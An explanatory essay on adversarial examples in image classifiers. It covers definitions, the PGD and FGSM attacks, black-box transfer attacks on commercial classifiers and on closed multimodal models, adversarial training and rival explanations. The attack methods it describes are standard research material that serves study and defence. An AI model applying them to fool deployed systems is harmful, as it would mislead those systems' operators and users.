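# Interpreting Adversarial Examples: What They Do and Do Not Show About Model Vulnerability

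## What an adversarial example is and what it could be evidence of

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner after the addition of a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers had studied this kind of evasion in spam and malware filters since at least 2004, about a decade before the first experiments on deep neural networks.

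Researchers agree that the effect exists but disagree about what it is evidence of. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how they make and count these inputs.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, horse and ship. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. Each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

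A neural network is a function that takes in those numbers and returns one score per class. It is built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the one before. A last step turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

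Training sets the network's weights by running labelled pictures through it and computing a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

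An attacker can apply the same calculus to the picture. With the weights held fixed, the attacker computes, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, how the loss would change if that value went up a little. These slopes make up the gradient with respect to the input. Raising the values with a positive slope and lowering those with a negative one makes the network more wrong about this picture.

### The definition, and one pixel

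Petersen and Zech give a formal definition for two classes, which carries over to more. Write x for the original input, δ for the perturbation (the change added to it), h for the trained classifier and g for the "ground truth", meaning the class a person would assign. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the perturbation is no larger than the perturbation bound ε.
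- g(x + δ) = g(x): the true class stays the same, and the input still belongs to some class.
- h(x) = g(x) but h(x + δ) ≠ g(x + δ): the model was right before the change and is wrong after it.

The bars in the first condition denote a measure of the change's size. The most common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single value. Suppose the red value of one pixel is 120. Under an L∞ bound of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, or from 0.439 to 0.502 on the 0-to-1 scale. A value of 3 can go down only to 0, the minimum. The attacker may change all 3,072 values this way at once. The L2 measure is the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. A common L2 bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives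 a length of about 1.74, which exceeds that bound.

Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving an attacked image can round away very small changes. Of 120,000 attacked images in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), 7,370 were identical to their originals once saved, nearly all because of rounding.

A computer can check the first and third conditions, given the original label. A person has to check the second, and most researchers simply assume it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the usual definition assumes small changes don't alter the true class. That assumption is less safe than it sounds at 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered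 at that bound. A visibly altered image can still meet the second condition, since a speckled horse is still a horse, but it fails if it no longer shows a horse.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this directly. Of 10,000 test pictures, their best network misclassified 2,629 under attack, and they had three people and GPT-4 label those. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers, or one confident human, still gave it the original class. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid, and in 39% of those, most of the humans chose the same wrong class as the network. None of the 727 is an adversarial example by the definition above, although the benchmark scores every one as an error. The study was small, with only three human labellers, all from the research team. The network had also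 been trained to resist attack, and there is some evidence that attacks on such networks, unlike attacks on ordinary ones, change what a picture shows.

### Making them, moving them, training against them

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case. It repeats one update:

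xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The attack starts from the original picture or a random point near it. At each step, it computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. "Clip" keeps every value within ε of the original. Suppose the red value from earlier starts at 120, with α = 2 and ε = 8. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and clipping then holds it at 128.

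PGD needs the model's weights, which an outsider often lacks. The outsider may still succeed through transfer, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this on handwritten digits across several kinds of model. Decision trees misclassified 87% of the examples made for a logistic regression classifier. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on which model the examples were made for. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how either worked. For each service, they sent 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the answers, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of these examples and Google's misclassified 89%.

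Adversarial examples still transfer to commercial models that can describe pictures, but the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, so a rate quoted without its criterion means little. These attacks try to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, under a strict threshold of a 0.9 similarity score, its own attack succeeds between 3% and 12% of the time on six standard models. The two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks and the models differ.

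The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples of itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs PGD on each picture against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures with their original labels.

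### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers report a network's robustness as its robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines this as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the bound fools the network. Nobody can check every perturbation, because with 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 values, the number of permitted variants of a single image has about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Some of these images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

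The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how much a network's measured accuracy can depend on the attack. The same adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Carlini and colleagues report that most proposed defences are soon found to rest on faulty or incomplete evaluations. One recurring fault is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradient less useful to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Faulty evaluations continued after guidelines were published. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) cites 13 defences that came out after the guidelines and whose robustness later work found to be overstated. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check in which evaluators build a near-copy of the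 defended model, plant an adversarial example in it, and run the original attack. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the real model is not evidence of robustness. Passing the check is reassuring, but only a mathematical proof covering every permitted perturbation would give a lower limit on robustness.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered pictures and a robust accuracy of 0%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 hardened models at 8/255, and the most robust scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. That model gives up some ordinary accuracy for its robustness, scoring 93.6% on unaltered pictures against 99.5% for the best conventional classifier. These figures are averages, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that even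 a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

### Five conclusions

Suppose, then, that someone produces one adversarial example. It might serve as evidence for any of these:

1. This model errs on this input.
2. The error has a particular cause.
3. The model has not learned the concept.
4. Someone could exploit a deployed system.
5. Machines perceive differently from people.

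The example alone is almost enough to establish that the model errs. We still need to check that the model got the original right, that the saved file still causes the error, and that people still give the picture its old label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the pictures they examined failed this last check. Measuring how often the model errs takes a whole test set, but a single error found this way can be informative because ordinary testing might never have found it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

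The cause is much harder to identify. Petersen and Zech sort the possibilities by two properties: whether the classifier is as accurate as it could be on the kind of data it will be used on, and whether that data covers every input a person could put in a class. If both hold, there are no adversarial examples. If the classifier is that accurate but the data leaves gaps, adversarial examples can lie in the gaps. Photographs leave such gaps, since a camera would not produce a photograph with computed noise added. If the classifier is less accurate than it could be, adversarial examples can also occur among ordinary inputs, though they need not. One misclassified picture is compatible with several of these situations, and Salvatore and colleagues list at least four rival explanations in the literature. Choosing among them takes an experiment that changes only the suspected cause and produces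 a result the other explanations would not predict.

Whether a model has learned the concept of a cat depends partly on what "learned" means. In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that models are not learning concepts "in a robust manner", which is a much weaker claim than saying they are not learning them at all. The 2018 lecture notes are even more cautious. They describe the fragility as unsurprising, and not necessarily a failure of the models themselves, because standard training minimises the average loss on ordinary data and takes no account of an adversary. To conclude that a model has no concept of a cat because a perturbation fooled it, an author has to say what having the concept requires, test for that in other ways as well, and apply the same standard to people.

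Whether someone could exploit a deployed system depends on the attacker as well as the model, so assessing this requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues call the small-perturbation setting "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They note that road-sign attacks on self-driving cars, a popular example, may earn a real attacker little money. A malware author doesn't need to keep the change small, as long as the program still runs and does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still expect a model that fails against small perturbations to fail in more realistic settings too, which seems right. But showing that a particular system is at risk requires attacking the whole system through inputs an outsider can reach, and identifying someone who would gain from the attack.

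Carlini and colleagues take the gap in robustness between humans and machines to suggest a "fundamental difference" in how they reach decisions, and they may be right. Testing this requires showing human subjects the same images and controlling viewing time, since people in a hurry make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. Even with more subjects, the comparison would be uneven, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient and search for its worst case, but nobody can do that to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of their attacked images correctly, but they add that this doesn't measure how people would do if an attack targeted them directly.

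Authors can also include a non-claim, an explicit statement of which conclusions their work does not assert. Omitting one can cause problems. Carlini and David Wagner once tested defences against an attacker unaware of them, solely to show that some failed even then. Carlini and colleagues report that the two later regretted not making this clear and discouraged others from citing the paper to support studying such a weak attacker.

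## The panda image and the linear explanation

In 2013, Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and five colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and suspected that they occur because networks behave too irregularly. In 2014, Goodfellow, Szegedy and Jonathon Shlens argued nearly the opposite, that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Their paper contains the field's best-known picture, a panda that a network labels a gibbon.

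### Errors next to every image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated finding an adversarial example as an optimisation problem: given an image and a wrong label, find the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that makes the network output that label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network, including AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They made AlexNet label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with changes averaging 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel value.

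Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The same changes also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples made for the first network raised the second one's error rate only to 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to an average size of 0.1, the error rate reached 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The networks shared no training images, so the errors could not come only from the quirks of one training set.

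Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" scattered through the space of possible images. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. Similarly, a network could classify nearly every image correctly and still misclassify some image very close to each one. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such errors occur. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later objected that the analogy does not explain why training would produce so strange a function.

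Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They noted that this large product doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out. The slides from a November 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, call this line of explanation "not very persuasive" because the limit describes the whole input space, not the neighbourhood of any image.

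Some early readers doubted the finding. Neocleous and Schizas (2014), in *On the Claim for the Existence of "Adversarial Examples"*, called it premature because Szegedy and colleagues had tested only feedforward networks, in which signals never loop back as they do in the brain, and nobody had proved that every network has adversarial examples. Neocleous and Schizas accepted that the problem would be serious if it were universal, but they expected that someone could find networks that classify adversarial examples correctly. They were right that other architectures were untested, but Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples only as "somewhat universal", and a claim about the networks they tested doesn't require a proof covering all networks. Finding a network that correctly classifies another network's adversarial examples wouldn't settle much either. Of the two networks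 trained on separate halves of MNIST, the second correctly classified most of the first one's adversarial examples but still had its own.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought the pockets unnecessary. They began with the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the list of weights and x for the inputs, so that the score is w·x. An attacker who adds a perturbation η gets

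w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so the perturbation is η = ε · sign(w). Each change then raises the score by ε times the size of the corresponding weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn in total.

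Many ImageNet networks take photographs 224 pixels by 224 with three colour values per pixel, so n is 150,528. Let ε be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file records. Then

εmn = (1/255) × m × 150,528 ≈ 590m

No value has changed by more than one step, but the score has changed as much as it would if 590 inputs of average weight had each gone from zero to its maximum value.

If the attacker instead picks the signs at random, some changes raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. If the weights are all equal in size, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 1.5m. The aligned change is therefore 388 times as effective as the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. For MNIST's 784 inputs, the ratio is 28. Random noise fails because it almost never lines up with the weights, so its weakness can be explained without pockets.

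### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that a deep network, though not a linear classifier, comes close enough to being one. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. For example, a neuron that only replaces negative sums with zero is linear for positive sums.

If the loss J is roughly linear near an image x, then

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·g

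where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of the weights. The most damaging change of at most ε per input is therefore

η = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient calculation and amounts to PGD with a single step of size ε from the original picture.

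The panda image is a photograph altered to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Goodfellow reports in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for general readers, that the network went from 60% confidence in "panda" to 99% in "gibbon". He adds that the change applied to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image. If so, anyone who saved the altered panda as an ordinary image file would get the original back. The picture shows that GoogLeNet errs on a certain list of numbers, but not that anyone could deliver those numbers in a file. Still, part of the argument was that the file format couldn't record the change, since a classifier has no good reason to react to differences so small that a camera discards them.

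Goodfellow and colleagues also used larger changes to measure error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM made a softmax classifier, which is linear until it converts scores into probabilities, misclassify 99.9% of digits. A maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its full range is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

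### Tests of the rival explanations

If adversarial examples lie in small pockets, changing an image steadily in one direction should move it in and out of error. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the model's scores for all ten digits. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of step sizes.

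Later studies of other networks also found that the regions of error are broad. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested how much random noise it took to change the wrong label of an adversarial image. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the change that had caused the error, although the correct label of an unaltered picture was more stable still. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an estimate by Tramèr and colleagues that adversarial examples fill a continuous space of about 25 dimensions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and searched outward from each for the nearest change of label, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to fifty directions. The distance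 to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, both along those directions and between them. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated.

The word "pocket" is still somewhat useful, because an image can have a great many separate regions around it, though each can be broad in many directions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that push more than a hundred images into a hundred arbitrarily chosen classes, and uses a simple model to estimate that roughly 10¹⁰⁰ separate regions of confident classification surround every image.

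Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two possible defenses on MNIST. The first was generative training, in which a model learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. The generative model they attacked misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones, though they allowed that some other kind of generative training might do better. The second was averaging several networks, in case their individual quirks cancelled out. An average of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at one member. These results count against both defenses, but they are not direct evidence for the linear explanation, since a non-linear fault common to all twelve networks would have given the same result.

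The test of transfer is more direct. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a change aligned with one network's weights is also aligned with the others'. If so, a linear model should make the same errors as a deep one. They took adversarial examples made for a maxout network and ran them through two other models. When both the maxout network and a softmax classifier, which is linear, were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so it behaves much less linearly. When it and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 54.3% of the time.

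That difference is good evidence that something linear is shared. The 54.3% agreement also needs explaining, because two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in the RBF network. It could equally arise because some digits look alike, so that any model that misclassifies a 4 tends to label it a 9. A later account attributes transfer to useful patterns in the data that different models all learn.

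### "Sufficient" and "primary"

Goodfellow and colleagues state their claim about linearity at several strengths. They conclude in the derivation that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality". They write in the introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and argue in the abstract that the "primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability is their linear nature.

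These claims need different evidence. The arithmetic and the attacks on softmax classifiers support the first. Showing that linearity is sufficient would require showing that every high-dimensional linear classifier is vulnerable. The claim in the abstract is about what happens in real deep networks, and one could accept the other two claims and still reject it. The abstract also leaves out a qualification that Goodfellow and colleagues make in the body of the paper, where they write that their hypothesis explains a significant proportion, but not all, of the maxout network's mistakes and of the mistakes that carry over between models. In his article for general readers, Goodfellow likewise says that it explains "many of the mistakes".

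### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin dispute the middle claim. They agree that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but point out that the score w·x, which the shift has to overcome, grows too. If both grow at the same rate, extra inputs give the attacker no advantage.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and training a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of digits took a change of total length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Using fifty times as many pixels did not make the problem worse. But they made the larger digits by interpolation, so the new pixels carried little new information. A larger picture with real extra detail would give a classifier more faint patterns to rely on, and the result might differ.

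They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. It sorts images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is either all black or all white. After training, the weights were near zero on the left and near one on the right. A white-sided image therefore scores about 5,000, a black-sided one about 0, and the boundary lies at 2,500. An attack with ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 157, far less than the roughly 2,500 needed to reach the boundary. To cross it, the attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

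Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, take these two experiments to refute the linear account. The experiments do refute the claim that linear behavior in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. They don't refute the weaker claim that linear models can have adversarial examples, and they don't directly test what happens in deep networks.

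Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the angle of the class boundary rather than by dimension. Suppose one class is at the point (−1, 0) on a plane and the other is at (1, 0). A vertical line through the origin separates them and lies at distance 1 from each. If the line is tilted by an angle θ, it still separates the two points, but its distance from each falls to cos θ. At 81 degrees that distance is 0.16, so a small push can move a point across the line. The tilt doesn't affect measured accuracy, because all the data points lie on the horizontal axis.

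The effect persists even though real images vary at least a little in most directions. Tanay and Griffin describe a case where the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the average image.

Linear classifiers tilt when they overfit, that is, when they fit accidents of the training data. Tanay and Griffin varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, and measured the angle between each classifier and one that compares a digit with the average 3 and the average 7. As the penalty weakened, the angle grew from about 4 degrees to about 83. At the weak end of this range, the error rate on new digits rose, and the adversarial changes turned from visible strokes into faint speckle like that on the panda. Szegedy and colleagues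 had already found that strengthening the penalty on their linear digit classifiers increased the change needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, although test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

Tanay and Griffin then hypothesised, without testing any deep networks, that these networks suffer from a curved version of the same tilting, also caused by overfitting. This fits poorly with the evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, since each network should overfit its own half in its own way. Goodfellow also reports trying several standard remedies for overfitting on deep networks, including weight penalties, noise and averaging over models, without success. Tanay and Griffin would reply that nobody yet knew how to regularise a deep network effectively, as they admit in their paper.

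### One step or many

Another objection to the linear explanation is that extra steps make attacks on deep networks more effective. If the loss were linear within the bound, its gradient would be the same everywhere in that region, so every step of PGD would follow the same signs and the attack would end up exactly where FGSM lands in one step. In practice, extra steps helped against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and Salvatore and colleagues infer from the general superiority of iterative attacks that local non-linearity is a critical factor. However, the results on Mądry and colleagues' network can also support the linear explanation, because a single step did three-quarters as much damage as twenty.

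Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the straight-line prediction holds. They studied encoders, the parts of image networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class. They moved away from each picture in random directions and recorded the distance at which the encoder's response first differed from the prediction by more than 10%. Across seven ordinarily trained encoders, the typical distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 of a grey level, where one grey level is 1/255. The prediction failed even sooner in the direction to which an encoder is most sensitive, where the response at slightly more than one grey level was less than a fifth of its predicted length. So for a real network, a figure like 590m at ε = 1/255 would be a large overestimate.

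The linear approximation predicted the direction of changes in the score much better than their size. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined a method that takes one small step along the sign of a gradient, as FGSM does. The score moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. They also examined DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps just past the predicted boundary. If the networks were linear, the first step would always change the label. It did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the network, and most of the rest needed only a few more steps.

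These curved responses close to an image make the gradient there a poor guide to how much a change to the image will affect the model's output. They are compatible with the straight segments that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted, which extend over much longer distances.

Research on networks trained to resist attack makes it even harder to blame linearity itself, because their resistance seems to come from a gentler slope rather than more curvature. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundaries near images, which makes them more like the flat boundary of a linear classifier. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that it greatly reduces the network's predicted response to a small change in the input, while the range over which the prediction holds stays about the same.

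Three parts of the linear explanation still hold. Many small aligned changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output, the gradient's sign is a useful direction of attack, and the regions of error are broad. A network is vulnerable when its response is steep compared with the distance to the decision boundary. Linearity doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves the response so steep, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey written six years after the panda image, found no universally accepted hypothesis for why adversarial examples exist.

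### Confident answers about nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) appeared in the same month as the panda paper. It describes "fooling images", which mean nothing to people but which a network assigns to a class with near certainty. This seems to be the reverse of the problem Szegedy and colleagues had shown, where networks react to changes that people can't see. Fooling images are not adversarial examples in the sense defined earlier, because a picture of static has no true class to preserve.

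Nguyen and colleagues evolved the images. A program altered pictures at random, kept those that raised AlexNet's confidence in some class, and repeated the process. When it altered pixels independently, 20,000 generations produced static that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. It failed for most classes, and the median confidence was 21.59%. When it instead evolved small programs that draw patterns, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that these patterns would be recognisable. Most weren't, though many contained a feature of the intended class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". The researchers concluded that evolution only has to produce the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything a typical member has.

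Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class made no difference on MNIST, even after fifteen rounds. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, so each class gets far more territory than its real examples occupy. An image deep inside that territory can get a confident label while resembling nothing in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that linearity predicts this, because a linear score keeps growing with distance, and that no evolutionary search is needed. When they fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of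 cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. An RBF network never assigned any digit more than 50%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that ImageNet might be harder, and Nguyen and colleagues' trouble with independent pixels suggests that it is. Still, the linear account is most convincing for images like these, which are far from any real image, because network scores are nearly linear there.

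### Eight misconceptions

Goodfellow's article for general readers corrects eight beliefs about adversarial examples. The correction about human vision raises separate questions, but evidence supports several of the others. Transfer attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers confirmed that attackers do not need access to the model. Goodfellow and his colleagues could fool every kind of model they tried, including simple nearest-neighbour classifiers, so deep learning is not uniquely vulnerable. Refusing to process suspicious inputs is not a full solution, because an attacker such as a spammer still benefits when a system refuses.

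The conclusion about small pockets is right, but the support for it is odd. Goodfellow writes that most arbitrary points in space are misclassified, and gives the example of a network that confidently labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses. That result concerns fooling images and doesn't show how errors are arranged around a photograph of a horse. The straight-line walks and noise probes are better evidence for that.

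Goodfellow disputes the belief that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice, but this correction has held up worse than his others. He concedes that they are very unlikely to arise naturally, but argues that training against them also makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. That was true of his MNIST network, whose error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, however, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best conventional classifier.

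## Geometric explanations, from nested spheres to the space of images a network accepts

The linear explanation attributes adversarial examples to the way networks respond to their inputs. Other researchers have looked at the space the inputs lie in. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every point, because distance and volume behave very differently there than in three dimensions. This is easiest to see in a task far simpler than recognising photographs.

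### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each point has 500 coordinates. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, so anyone can compute whether a perturbation has changed the true class instead of having to judge it.

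They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, where it made no errors. They then searched for errors using a version of PGD that puts the point back on its own sphere after every step, so the search only visits points the data could have contained. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, and the outer sphere is 0.3 away. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although some may have existed.

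All these errors lie on the spheres themselves. For this task, then, adversarial examples can't be blamed on gaps that the data never covers.

A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still be wrong so close by. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the z's are the point's coordinates (after a rotation) and the α's are numbers that the network learns. The network assigns a point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every α lies between 0.59 and 1, and training on an unlimited supply of new points achieved this. Training on only a million points gave a network that also made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its α's were out of range (325 of the 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). A typical point is spread about evenly over all 500 directions, so the α's that are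 too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards the directions where α is too high, so the low α's no longer offset the high ones.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. Within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again, because training lowers the average loss, which a few bad directions barely affect.

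### Why a small error rate is enough

The squares of the coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045 in size. If we choose a direction and call it north, the point's height above the equator is one coordinate, so it is almost certainly close to zero. Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

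Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

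A single cap is the best case for the network. By an older theorem of the isoperimetric kind (which relate the size of a region to the size of its edge), no other arrangement of the same total area stays further from the rest of the sphere on average. Gilmer and colleagues use it to derive a limit:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ roughly Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 99% accuracy this is 2.33, and dividing by √500, or 22.4, gives 0.10. The limit is the same for every architecture and training method, and it rises very slowly as accuracy improves. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

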